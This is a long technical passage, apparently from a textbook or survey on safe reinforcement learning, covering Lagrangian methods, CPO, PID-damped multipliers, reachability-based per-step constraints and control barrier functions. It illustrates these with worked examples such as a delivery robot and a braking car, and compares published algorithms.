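One remedy is to average the policies that the algorithm produces as λ moves above and below the critical value. For the robot, using "always short" half the time and "always long" the other half gives the right mixture. This is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour, and storing every past network is impractical.

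Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose treating λ as part of the state. The agent learns what to do at every value of λ, and λ keeps changing after training. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every constraint with probability 1, and that the reward is close to the best possible. Suppose the robot adds 100 × (cost − 0.01) to λ after each delivery. A fall raises λ by 99, and a trip without a fall lowers it by 1. If λ is 200 when the robot falls, the robot will take the long route for the next 99 trips. Unlike the fixed 50:50 policy, this one responds to past falls, because λ records how far the robot has gone over budget.

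Many algorithms avoid exact ties by adding a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, to the reward. With a bonus of weight 1, the robot's best p falls smoothly as the price rises. For a budget of 0.005, which requires p = 0.25, a price of about 255 makes p = 0.25 the only best choice. However, the bonus also encourages random behaviour in states where the budget doesn't require it.

### When the model is uncertain

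The duality gap can reappear if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and wants guarantees for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that must meet their constraints under every model in a given set and are judged by their lowest expected reward over that set. It gives an example with two states and two actions in which the gap is positive. One action always keeps the agent in the first state, and the other moves it to the second with a probability known only to lie within an interval.

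The earlier proof fails because a policy's occupation measure depends on the transition probabilities. With many possible models, a policy has many occupation measures, and the worst model for its reward may not be the worst for its cost. Mixing two policies therefore no longer guarantees a mixture of their worst-case values. A positive gap removes the usual argument that multiplier-based algorithms succeed, though some may still work. The paper's algorithm works on the constrained problem directly, without a multiplier.

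### PPO-Lagrangian

The best-known learning algorithm of this kind combines a Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training neural-network policies in small steps. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a baseline for Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. It relies on the advantage A(s, a), the change in expected future reward if the agent takes action a now, instead of choosing as its policy usually would, and then follows the policy as before. A cost advantage is the same quantity for cost. Each round of training has five steps:

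1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the reward and cost of every step.
2. The algorithm estimates the expected cost J_c and uses the two critics to estimate a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for each action taken.
3. It updates the price with λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − d)), where K sets the speed.
4. It combines the advantages into A_r − λA_c, often divided by 1 + λ so that a high price doesn't cause huge steps.
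5. PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely, while discouraging large changes in any action's probability.

It takes time for λ to reach the right level. Suppose λ starts at 0, K is 1,000, and the delivery robot always takes the short route at first. Its cost is then 0.01 over budget, so λ rises by 10 per round. λ reaches 200 after 20 rounds, and until then the robot falls twice as often as the budget allows. A larger K shortens this phase but makes λ fluctuate more with chance variation in each batch.

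Setting λ to its best value for the current policy does not help either. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ when the policy is fixed. The λ that minimises it is therefore 0 if the policy is under budget and the largest allowed value if it is over, however small the difference.

### Damping the oscillation

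Small steps can make the policy and the multiplier λ oscillate. If an algorithm adjusts the robot's p directly by gradient steps, p changes in proportion to 4 − 0.02λ, and λ changes in proportion to 0.02p − 0.01. When the steps are very small, p and λ circle around 0.5 and 200 without ever settling, like a pendulum without friction. In larger problems, the curvature of the reward and cost can damp the oscillation, but the robot's reward and cost are linear in p, so they provide no damping.

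*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explained the oscillation with control theory. The usual update makes λ a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The sum grows while the cost is above d, so the penalty peaks just as the cost falls back to d. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ slowly falls, and the cost rises above d again.

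Their remedy is to compute λ from three terms, as in the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers common in industry:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_c − d, and I is the running sum of excesses, which cannot go below zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. It raises the penalty on cost while the cost is rising, even if the policy is still within budget.

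Suppose the budget is 25, K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0. In one round the cost is 45 and the running sum is 100, so λ = 0.1 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 3. In the next round the cost drops to 30 and the sum rises to 105, so λ falls to 0.1 × 5 + 0.01 × 105 = 1.55. With the integral term alone, λ would have risen from 1 to 1.05, even though the cost had already fallen most of the way back to the budget. In the pendulum equations, the proportional term acts as friction. The integral term is still necessary, because without it λ would return to zero whenever the cost reached the budget, and the cost would rise again.

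PID control damped the oscillations in simulated robots, but the designer has to tune three gains. When there are several budgets, each has its own multiplier, and each multiplier affects the policy that the others respond to. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control on a task with several budgets and found it fairly stable only in a narrow range of gains.

### Constrained policy optimization

With a multiplier, a policy may go over budget for many rounds before the multiplier takes full effect. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that instead tries to keep every policy during training within the budget by predicting a new policy's cost before the agent uses it.

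The difficulty is that a new policy may lead the agent to states the old one seldom visited. The exact change in cost is the average of A_c over the states and actions of the new policy, divided by 1 − γ. The algorithm has data only from the old policy, so it averages over the old policy's states and corrects only for the new action probabilities. The prediction is accurate if the two policies are similar. CPO therefore restricts the search to a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current one is at most δ. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each update solves this problem:

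- maximise the average of A_r under the new policy's actions
- subject to J_c(πₖ) + (average of A_c)/(1 − γ) ≤ d
- and an average KL divergence of at most δ

For a neural network, even this problem takes too much computation to solve exactly. The practical algorithm treats the reward and cost as linear functions of the change in the network's weights, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. It can then find the best step by solving a small problem with one multiplier for each limit, even if the network has thousands of weights. It recalculates these multipliers for every update, so they don't accumulate past violations. Before accepting a step, it checks the sampled estimates and shortens the step until they meet the limits. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, it takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost.

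CPO applies the budget at each update, so it reaches the delivery robot's mixture at p = 0.5, which no penalty weight can single out. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.3 with δ = 0.01 and exact estimates. The trust region allows p to move by about 0.065 in the first update, to 0.365, and the second takes it to about 0.43. The third would take it slightly past 0.5, but the budget stops it at exactly 0.5.

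### The worst case for a CPO update

Achiam and colleagues also proved how far a single update can exceed the budget:

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, if the agent chooses one action with the new policy and then returns to the old one.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, √(2δ) is 0.141, and dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the result by 10,000. The bound is therefore d + 1,400ε. If each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. With a budget of 25, the bound exceeds 100 once ε is above 0.054, about a twentieth of the cost of a single unsafe step. A change of that size in one state therefore makes the bound weaker than the limit that holds for every policy.

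A smaller trust region tightens the bound only slowly. If ε were fixed at 1, keeping the possible excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, which is two million times smaller. In practice, ε usually also shrinks as the two policies become more similar, so δ need not be that small. The paper also derives an update that provably never exceeds the budget if training starts within it, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

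The bound describes a worst case, and in the paper's simulations the cost stayed close to its limit. For typical settings, however, the theorem does not guarantee the same result on other tasks. The theorem also assumes an exact solution to each update, while the practical algorithm uses samples and approximations. To allow for the resulting errors, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

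### Methods in 2025 and 2026

CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PID control date from 2017 to 2020, and recent papers mostly use them as baselines or starting points. Using a multiplier remains the more popular approach. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among algorithms that learn without a model of the environment. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) report in *SGPC* that most safe reinforcement learning methods alternate between updating a policy and a multiplier.

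Much of the new work changes how the multiplier is updated. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates how the cost is drifting as the policy learns and adjusts λ to cancel the drift. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. The method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and gradually moves to d. This avoids sudden jumps in λ, but if the first policy is over budget, the target allows later policies to be over budget for a while too.

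Yu and colleagues calculate a new λ from each batch, using a formula whose value changes smoothly around the budget. The formula adds the average cost of all episodes to a second average that gives more weight to high-reward episodes, and λ becomes positive when the sum exceeds the budget d. With a budget of 25, averages of 15 and 20 would make λ positive, so the penalty can begin while the policy is still within budget. The method provably reaches the best policy only if one of its settings has a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

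Many current algorithms are "off-policy", meaning they also learn from data collected by earlier policies. They need fewer new episodes than PPO, but their critics can be wrong about actions the current policy rarely takes. Two common examples are SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian, which add a multiplier to the standard algorithms soft actor-critic and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. Liu and colleagues add a second training signal to both. When the cost critic predicts that an action will lead to a cost above the budget, their method samples similar actions and trains the policy towards one with a lower predicted excess. The method changes only the training, so the agent still takes whatever action its policy chooses.

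CPO's successors keep the trust region and change what the budget covers. For example, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term for extreme costs to CPO's cost limit. According to *CAPSULE* (2026), CPO's main drawbacks are the heavy computation needed to measure the trust region and the errors from approximation and sampling.

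## Constraints that must hold at every step

A per-step constraint applies to each step separately, so an agent can't make up for harm at one step with restraint at another, as it can under a budget. Zhao and colleagues call an MDP with such constraints a state-wise constrained Markov decision process (SCMDP). It has the same parts as a CMDP, but it allows a policy only if each cost cᵢ is at most its limit wᵢ on every transition the policy can produce.

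For the delivery robot, a fall has a cost of 1. With any per-step limit w below 1, the robot must always take the long route, and it earns 6. With a limit of 1 or more, it can always take the short route and earn 10. Under an expected-cost budget d, the best reward instead rises steadily from 6 to 10 as d goes from 0 to 0.02.

### Four conditions with one name

At least four different conditions go by the name of a per-step or state-wise constraint:

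- a limit on the state: m(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every t
- a limit on the cost of each action: c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w at every t
- either of these with probability 1
- a limit on the expected cost at each step: E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ wₜ at every t

An agent that knows the cost function can check a limit on actions before it acts. If a motor's maximum torque is 50 and an action needs 60, the action is forbidden, whatever would happen next. A limit on the state is harder to respect because the agent can only influence the next state, so it has to predict where each action leads.

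The first two formulas leave out probability. This is harmless if the system and policy are deterministic, because the starting state then determines the whole episode. If the episode involves randomness, the formulas need the qualifier "with probability 1".

The limit on expected cost is much weaker. If the delivery robot's expected cost at each step must be at most 0.01, the robot can take the short route half the time, earn 8 and fall once in 100 trips, as it can under a budget of 0.01. In longer episodes, this limit prevents the agent from concentrating its expected harm in a few steps. It also implies a budget. With a limit of 0.01 at every step and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted total is at most 1. But the limit applies to an average over episodes. Averaging the safety margin would be worse, because positive margins can offset negative ones. A car that stays 10 metres clear of a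 barrier in half its episodes and ends up 10 metres past it in the other half has an average margin of zero.

Labels in the literature don't reliably show which condition a paper uses. The "state constraint" that Wachi and colleagues list caps the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, so it is an expected-cost budget. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, limit the number of unsafe steps in an episode to D and aim to bring D towards zero. With D = 10, their formula would allow ten collisions in an episode. Each condition becomes a per-step constraint only when its threshold is exactly zero.

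### Safe now, but already lost

A car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/10 = 40 metres. Suppose the only constraint is that the car must not hit the wall. At 30 metres from the wall, the car satisfies the constraint, but no action can prevent a crash. With full braking, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 metres per second. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, the car satisfies the constraint for about 20 more steps before the crash.

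The car can avoid the wall only if its distance is at least speed²/10. That is 10 metres at 10 metres per second, 40 metres at 20 and 90 metres at 30. The combinations of distance and speed that meet this condition are the car's feasible set, the states from which some policy can satisfy the per-step constraint from then on.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also defines a feasible set for each policy. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A car travelling at that speed 45 metres from an obstacle is therefore outside the policy's feasible set, although a policy that braked hard enough would stop in time. Each policy's feasible set is contained in the largest feasible set, which includes every state from which some policy can stay safe.

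The feasible set can be much smaller than the set of states that satisfy the constraint now. In one of Yu and colleagues' test problems, a point moves along a line. Its position must stay between −5 and 5, and its speed must not exceed 5. Its acceleration is at most 0.5 in either direction, so its stopping distance is its speed squared. A point moving at speed 5 from the centre needs a distance of 25 to stop but has only 5. Only about 42% of the states that satisfy both limits are feasible.

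The agent is free to pursue reward while it is well inside the feasible set, and has to take the safest action only at the edge. At 60 metres from the wall, for example, the car can keep its speed for another second before it has to brake. If the policy always took the safest action, the car would brake everywhere and never complete a delivery.

In a feasible state, an action is permitted if its own cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to is feasible. An agent that starts in a feasible state and takes only permitted actions therefore always stays in feasible states. The problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to feasible states and permitted actions, so if the numbers of states and actions are finite, some deterministic policy is optimal. Under an expected-cost budget, the best policy may need to be random. Randomizing can't make a forbidden action acceptable under a per-step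 constraint, because even a small chance of taking it breaks the constraint. In a finite model with known transitions, a computer can find the permitted actions exactly, as the section on action masks and shields explains.

### The worst moment instead of the total

For larger problems, control theorists describe the feasible set with a function. The method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let V(s) be the smallest safety margin that the agent will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible:

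V(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the minimum of m(sₜ) over all t

A state is feasible exactly when V(s) ≥ 0. For the car, m is the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it, and V is m minus the stopping distance, speed²/10. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, so V is 10 at 50 metres from the wall and −10 at 30 metres, where the car can't stop in time.

In a deterministic system, V can be calculated one step at a time:

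V(s) = min( m(s), max over a of V(s′) )

Here s′ is the state that follows s under action a. The agent picks the action with the best future, and the minimum is the worse of that future and the present. If the worst moment is still to come, s has the same value as s′.

This equation has a flaw for learning, which is that it has false solutions. If V is −1,000 everywhere and no margin is that low, both sides equal −1,000. An algorithm that started from this guess would never move away from it. Researchers therefore add a discount:

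V(s) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min( m(s), max over a of V(s′) )

This can be read as a process that stops at the present step with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues. Only the present margin counts if it stops, and the lower of the present margin and the future value counts if it continues. Each round of updates now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is only one solution and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

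The cost of discounting is some optimism about dangers that lie ahead, because the present margin always gets some weight. The effect on the car is easy to calculate if it makes ten decisions a second and drives at 20 metres per second:

| γ | V at 30 metres from the wall | Distance from which the car counts as feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | −10 | 40 metres |
| 0.999 | −9.5 | 39.5 metres |
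| 0.99 | −5.0 | 35 metres |
| 0.9 | +16 | 14 metres |

With γ = 0.9, the function gives a comfortable margin for a car that is certain to crash. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the exact one.

The recursion for expected cost uses a sum where this one uses a minimum. For a fixed policy, the expected cost is V_c(s) = c + γ E[V_c(s′)], where c is the current step's cost, so every unsafe step adds to the total.

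The minimum, V, gives an earlier warning than the total future cost. If cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the total under full braking is 0 whether the car is 41 or 200 metres from the wall. V is 1 at 41 metres and 160 at 200 metres, so it measures how close the car is to the edge of the feasible set.

But the minimum ignores every violation except the worst one. Suppose an agent can't avoid breaking a distance limit and can choose between one breach of 2 metres and a hundred breaches of 1 metre. The minimum is −2 for the first choice and −1 for the second, so the hundred breaches count as better. If the breaches were summed, the totals would be 2 and 100, and the single breach would count as better. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and add that the minimum gives a weak signal for training.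 If a policy improves at every moment except the worst, the value from earlier states doesn't change.

### Learning the worst-case value

When the transitions are unknown, a critic can learn V from experience, much as other critics learn expected reward or cost. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the discounted recursion using the critic's current estimate for the next state, and trains the critic towards the result.

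Yu and colleagues built this into reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). Their critic uses the next action that the current policy would choose, rather than the safest one, so it estimates that policy's own feasible set. In feasible starting states, the policy maximises reward subject to V ≥ 0. In infeasible ones, it minimises the worst violation, regardless of reward. The constraint alone gives no guidance there. A car 30 metres from a wall and unable to stop in time breaks the constraint whether or not it brakes, but it hits the wall at 10 metres per second if it brakes and at 20, with four times the energy, if it doesn't.

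On the moving-point problem, the learned feasible set closely matched a numerical solution. Yu and colleagues also tested a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circular path while staying between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5. Part of the circle lay outside this band, so perfect tracking was impossible. Over five runs, RCRL learned to follow the circle closely inside the band without violations. Two methods that penalized violations, one with a Lagrange multiplier and one with a fixed penalty, tracked the circle better but broke the altitude limits. With a method based on a hand-designed barrier function (the subject of the next section), the quadrotor also had no violations, but it moved only horizontally.

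RCRL's safety applies only to the finished policy. Early in training, RCRL broke constraints more often, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the method exploring the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. RCRL also assumes deterministic transitions.

Ganai and colleagues extended the approach to environments with random transitions. Their method, RESPO, learns the probability φ(s) that an agent starting from state s will ever enter an unsafe state. This probability is 1 if s is unsafe and otherwise the average of φ(s′) over the possible next states. For the delivery robot at the depot, φ is 0.02 if it takes the short route, 0 if it takes the long one and 0.01 if it chooses between them by coin toss. Using the φ of the safest policy, RESPO gives weight 1 − φ to expected reward and weight φ to reducing expected total cost. RESPO uses the sum of costs, whereas RCRL uses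 the worst violation. They prove that, in deterministic systems, using the sum makes an agent outside the feasible set return to it whenever possible, provided γ is close enough to 1.

In one test by Ganai and colleagues, a simulated robot had to press the right buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. To find out which part of RESPO mattered, they switched from the sum back to the worst-case value, and costs became very high. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero, which imposes the same requirement as a per-step constraint. It had few violations, but its reward was close to zero. A budget of zero may therefore be a poor way to train, even if it is the correct condition in theory.

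### When safe actions lie on both sides of an obstacle

A drone with an obstacle straight ahead can pass it on the left or the right. Many learning algorithms use a policy that samples actions from a bell curve. If the curve is centred between the two safe options, most of the sampled actions would steer the drone into the obstacle, so training usually settles on one side, which may be the worse one.

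Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, instead use a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in several small steps (five in this case). Such a policy can represent separate groups of good actions. Their safety critic directs the policy's training. To decide whether a state is feasible, the algorithm takes one action from the policy and seven random variations of it, and checks whether the critic rates the best of the eight as safe. If so, training moves the policy towards higher-reward actions among those the critic rates as safe. Otherwise, training moves it towards actions with a smaller worst violation. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.999 for the safety critic in their flight tasks, where the discounting error is small.

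They compared the method with four others on two tasks in which a simulated creature has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. Two of the rivals, CAL and ALGD, train with a multiplier on an expected-cost budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The other two are RESPO and a version of RCRL. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the figures are averages over five training runs:

| Method | Training target | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: unsafe steps | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: unsafe steps |
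|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | every step | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | every step | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RCRL | every step | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| CAL | budget of 25 | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | budget of 25 | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

On HalfCheetah, avoiding almost every violation did not reduce reward compared with the two budget methods. On Swimmer, ALGD earned about 9% more reward and stayed well within its budget. CAL and ALGD are designed only to keep unsafe steps to 25 or fewer, which partly explains their higher counts. RESPO needed ten times as many training steps as the others.

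RCRL is designed for constraints that must hold at every step, but its HalfCheetah average combines two very different outcomes. In two of the five runs, its Lagrange multiplier fell to about zero, which effectively removed the penalty, and the agent then broke the speed limit at almost every step.

### A separate price for every state

RCRL uses a neural network to represent its multiplier as a function of the state, λ(s). A single number is enough for one budget, but a per-step constraint applies from every starting state, so the Lagrangian needs a multiplier for each one. According to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained with one multiplier for all states tends to be too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones.

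At the best policy, λ(s) is zero wherever the constraint holds with room to spare and can be positive only where the constraint is just met. For the car, it is zero far from the wall and can be positive at the edge of the feasible set. In infeasible states no policy can remove the violation, so λ(s) keeps rising. Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value, at which point the reward in those states hardly matters.

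The single multipliers in the last section tend to oscillate because they respond late to changes in the policy, and using a network to set λ for each state makes this worse. Raising λ in a dangerous state during training also raises it in similar states that are safe. The network can also lose the λ it learned for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting that state.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. The first is to compute a target for each state and train the network to match it:

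target(s) = max( 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) )

F(s) measures how far the policy is from meeting the constraint from s onwards, and ρ is a penalty factor that rises during training to a maximum of 5. The usual method adjusts the network's weights directly in the direction that increases λ where the constraint is violated. Because of the network's structure, this can change λ(s) by quite a different amount than intended.

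The second change is to add a penalty of (ρ/2)F(s)² to the policy's objective in states that violate the constraint. The policy then responds to a violation before λ has had time to rise. The proportional term in PID control has a similar effect.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues measure violation as the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. This number can't be negative, so under a strict limit of zero the multiplier could rise but never fall. They allow a tolerance of 0.1 to keep policies from becoming too cautious. Suppose λ(s) is 2 and ρ is 5. If the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from s is 0.5, the target is 2 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4. If it is 0, the target is 2 + 5 × (0 − 0.1) = 1.5.

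Applied only at the starting state, this tolerance is an expected-cost budget of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, it allows a violation that is certain to happen 230 steps later. If the condition held in every state the agent visited, there could be no violations, because the count in an unsafe state is at least 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each, and it had the best overall combination of reward and safety of the eight algorithms compared. The oscillations returned when they went back to the usual way of updating the network. The learned multiplier λ also changed with speed in a way that made physical sense. As the agent moved faster, λ rose around an obstacle, because braking distances were longer, and fell inside it, because a fast agent leaves sooner. An older multiplier network rated almost everything as dangerous at high speed.

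### What is lost when the critic is learned

An agent that takes only permitted actions is certain to stay safe when V is exact, but not when V is learned. The critic can be wrong about states that were rare in its training data, and a single error that makes an unsafe action count as permitted is enough to let the agent leave the feasible set.

Li and colleagues show that the guarantee could be restored if the critic's error were never more than ε. The algorithm could then require a margin of at least ε instead of zero, and it would never accept an unsafe state or action by mistake. But nobody knows ε for a network trained on constantly changing data. Li and colleagues set the extra margin to zero in their experiments and call an accurate safety critic an open problem.

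Their tests with a three-dimensional quadrotor show how much risk remains. With the standard settings, the agent broke a constraint in 11 of 500 test episodes. When the algorithm checked 32 candidate actions per state during training instead of eight, there were no violations in 500 episodes, but the quadrotor ended about 40% further from its target. Even that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of one in 170 episodes.

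The convergence proofs don't close this gap. Yu and colleagues prove that RCRL converges to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, but their experiments use continuous ones. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires that the network can represent the multiplier exactly, and that reward is concave and the constraint function convex in the policy. The concavity and convexity conditions generally fail for neural network policies. In Zhao and colleagues' overview, none of the methods that train a single policy to be safe after convergence has a theoretical guarantee of safety at every step.

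### Harm just under the limit

Under a per-step constraint, all costs up to w are equally acceptable, however often they occur. With w = 0.1 and no discounting, an agent can accumulate a cost of 100 in 1,000 steps and 100,000 in a million. For any budget d, an episode with more than d/w steps can exceed the budget without ever violating the constraint.

A reward-maximising agent will cause as much harm as a per-step constraint allows, at every step, if doing so increases its reward. Suppose a controller runs a chemical plant that may release at most 1 kilogram of a pollutant per hour, and production rises with the amount released. The best policy releases 1 kilogram every hour, which is 8,760 kilograms a year. The limit may be adequate if the pollutant breaks down within an hour, but if it stays in a lake, the fish are exposed to the accumulated total.

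Lowering w reduces the total but also forbids brief peaks that may be harmless, like the drone's take-off in the earlier example. Alternatively, as Yu and colleagues point out, a designer can include the remaining budget in the state and require it never to fall below zero, which turns a limit on the total into a limit on each state.

The effect of a per-step limit also depends on the length of a step. If a robot acts ten times a second and the limit w is 0.1 per step, the robot can incur a cost of up to 1 per second. If an engineer upgrades the controller to 100 actions a second and leaves w unchanged, the robot can incur up to 10 per second. The algorithm checks a condition on the state only at each step, so it can miss violations between steps. At 20 metres per second and ten checks a second, a car moves 2 metres between checks and could cross a forbidden strip 1 metre wide without a recorded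 violation.

### When no policy can comply

Suppose a drone hovers 5 metres from a wall. At every step, a gust moves it by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the drone then returns to its original position. The chance that a gust carries it into the wall is about one in 3.5 million per step. At ten steps a second, the chance of a collision within 28 hours is about 25%. At 10 metres from the wall, the risk is too small to matter in practice, but it isn't zero. Because a normal distribution has no largest value, no policy keeps the drone safe with probability 1 at any distance from the wall, so the feasible set is empty.

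The constraint then no longer distinguishes between policies, since hovering at 10 metres and at 10 centimetres both violate it. The delivery robot would have the same problem if the long route had a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall. Both routes would break the per-step constraint, and the robot would have no permitted way to deliver a parcel. Under a budget of 0.01, its best policy would hardly change.

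One solution is to assume that disturbances are bounded. If no gust can move the drone more than 3 metres, it is safe with probability 1 anywhere more than 3 metres from the wall, but a gust that moves it 4 metres can break this guarantee. The other solution is to accept some probability of a violation. Ganai and colleagues do this in RESPO because, in many noisy environments, even the best policy has some chance of a violation from a large share of the states. Their formal problem requires the cost to be zero with probability 1 − φ(s), where φ is again the violation probability of the safest policy. If the safest policy has a 2% chance of a violation from some starting state, the constraint allows that 2%.

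## Control barrier functions

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability restricts an agent only at the edge of the feasible set, whereas a control barrier function h(s) limits how fast the system may approach the edge, and the limit tightens as it gets closer. If the designer has a model of the system, a small computation at each step can enforce this limit on any policy, even an untrained one.

The function h is zero or more on a set of safe states and negative elsewhere. In continuous time, the rule is

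dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 1, h may fall by at most 10 per second when it is 10, and by at most 1 per second when it is 1. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition from 1942. For an agent that acts in steps, the rule is

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ)

with η above 0 and at most 1. If η = 0.1, h can lose at most a tenth of its value per step.

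If a system starts with h ≥ 0 and always satisfies the rule, h stays nonnegative. In discrete time, applying the rule t times gives h(sₜ) ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h(s₀), where both factors are nonnegative. In continuous time, the derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which is nonnegative under the rule. So e^(αt)h never falls below its starting value h(0), and h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0) ≥ 0.

The proof assumes that the agent can always satisfy the rule, so a barrier function is valid only if every state with h ≥ 0 has at least one available action that does so. According to *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), the word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where an extra term in a cost function keeps the solution away from undesirable regions.

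### The braking car

The car from the last section can slow down by at most a = 5 metres per second squared. A suitable barrier function is

h = distance − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The distance to the wall shrinks at rate v. If the car brakes at rate b, its stopping distance shrinks at rate vb/a. Therefore dh/dt = −v(1 − b/a), and the rule becomes

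b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

When the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, h is 50 − 40 = 10. With α = 1, the car must brake at at least 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 metres per second squared. At 40 metres and the same speed, h is 0 and the car must brake at the full 5 metres per second squared.

The choice of α determines how early the braking starts. For a car at 20 metres per second:

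| α | Distance at which the car must start to brake | Required braking at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 metres | 3.75 |
| 1 | 60 metres | 2.5 |
| 2 | 50 metres | 0 |
| 5 | 44 metres | 0 |

A small α makes the car brake early and gently. A large α gives the agent more freedom, but the car starts braking later and increases its braking more steeply, so there is less time to correct an error.

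The distance alone is not a valid barrier function. If h is the distance, then dh/dt = −v, and braking doesn't appear in the rule. With α = 1, a car 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second just satisfies the rule, although it needs 40 metres to stop. The distance has relative degree 2, which means that braking affects its second derivative but not its first. Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem for the car, and Ames and colleagues extend the theory to constraints of higher relative degree.

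### The smallest correction

A safety filter applies the rule to an agent that knows nothing about it. At each step, the agent proposes an action u₀, and the filter finds the action u that solves this problem:

- minimise ‖u − u₀‖²
- subject to the barrier rule
- and the limits of the actuators, such as the maximum braking force

For many machines, the action has a linear effect on the motion. The barrier rule is then a linear inequality in u, and the problem is a quadratic program. A computer can solve a small one in well under a millisecond. If the rule requires braking of at least 2.5, the filter raises an agent's proposed 1 to 2.5 and leaves a proposed 4 unchanged.

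With several inputs, the filter picks the nearest permitted combination. Suppose a craft has two thrusters and the rule at some moment is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 4. A proposal of (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), and a proposal of (2, 0) becomes (3, 1). (If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, a mask or shield can simply block the unsafe ones.)

Sometimes no available action satisfies the rule. Filters then usually allow a shortfall, called slack, and penalize it heavily to keep it small. Suppose that η = 0.1 and the slack never exceeds 0.05. Then h at the next step is at least 0.9h − 0.05. Adding 0.5 to both sides shows that h + 0.5 satisfies the original rule, so h never falls below −0.5. In general, if the slack is at most ε wherever h ≥ −ε/η, then h never falls below −ε/η.

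### The first combination with reinforcement learning

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) puts such a filter around a learning agent. Its method, RL-CBF, starts from a rough model of the system and learns the model's errors from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. The filter allows for true motion that is worse than the estimate by a multiple of this uncertainty (a multiple of 2 corresponds to about 95% confidence), so it becomes less cautious as more data reduce the uncertainty.

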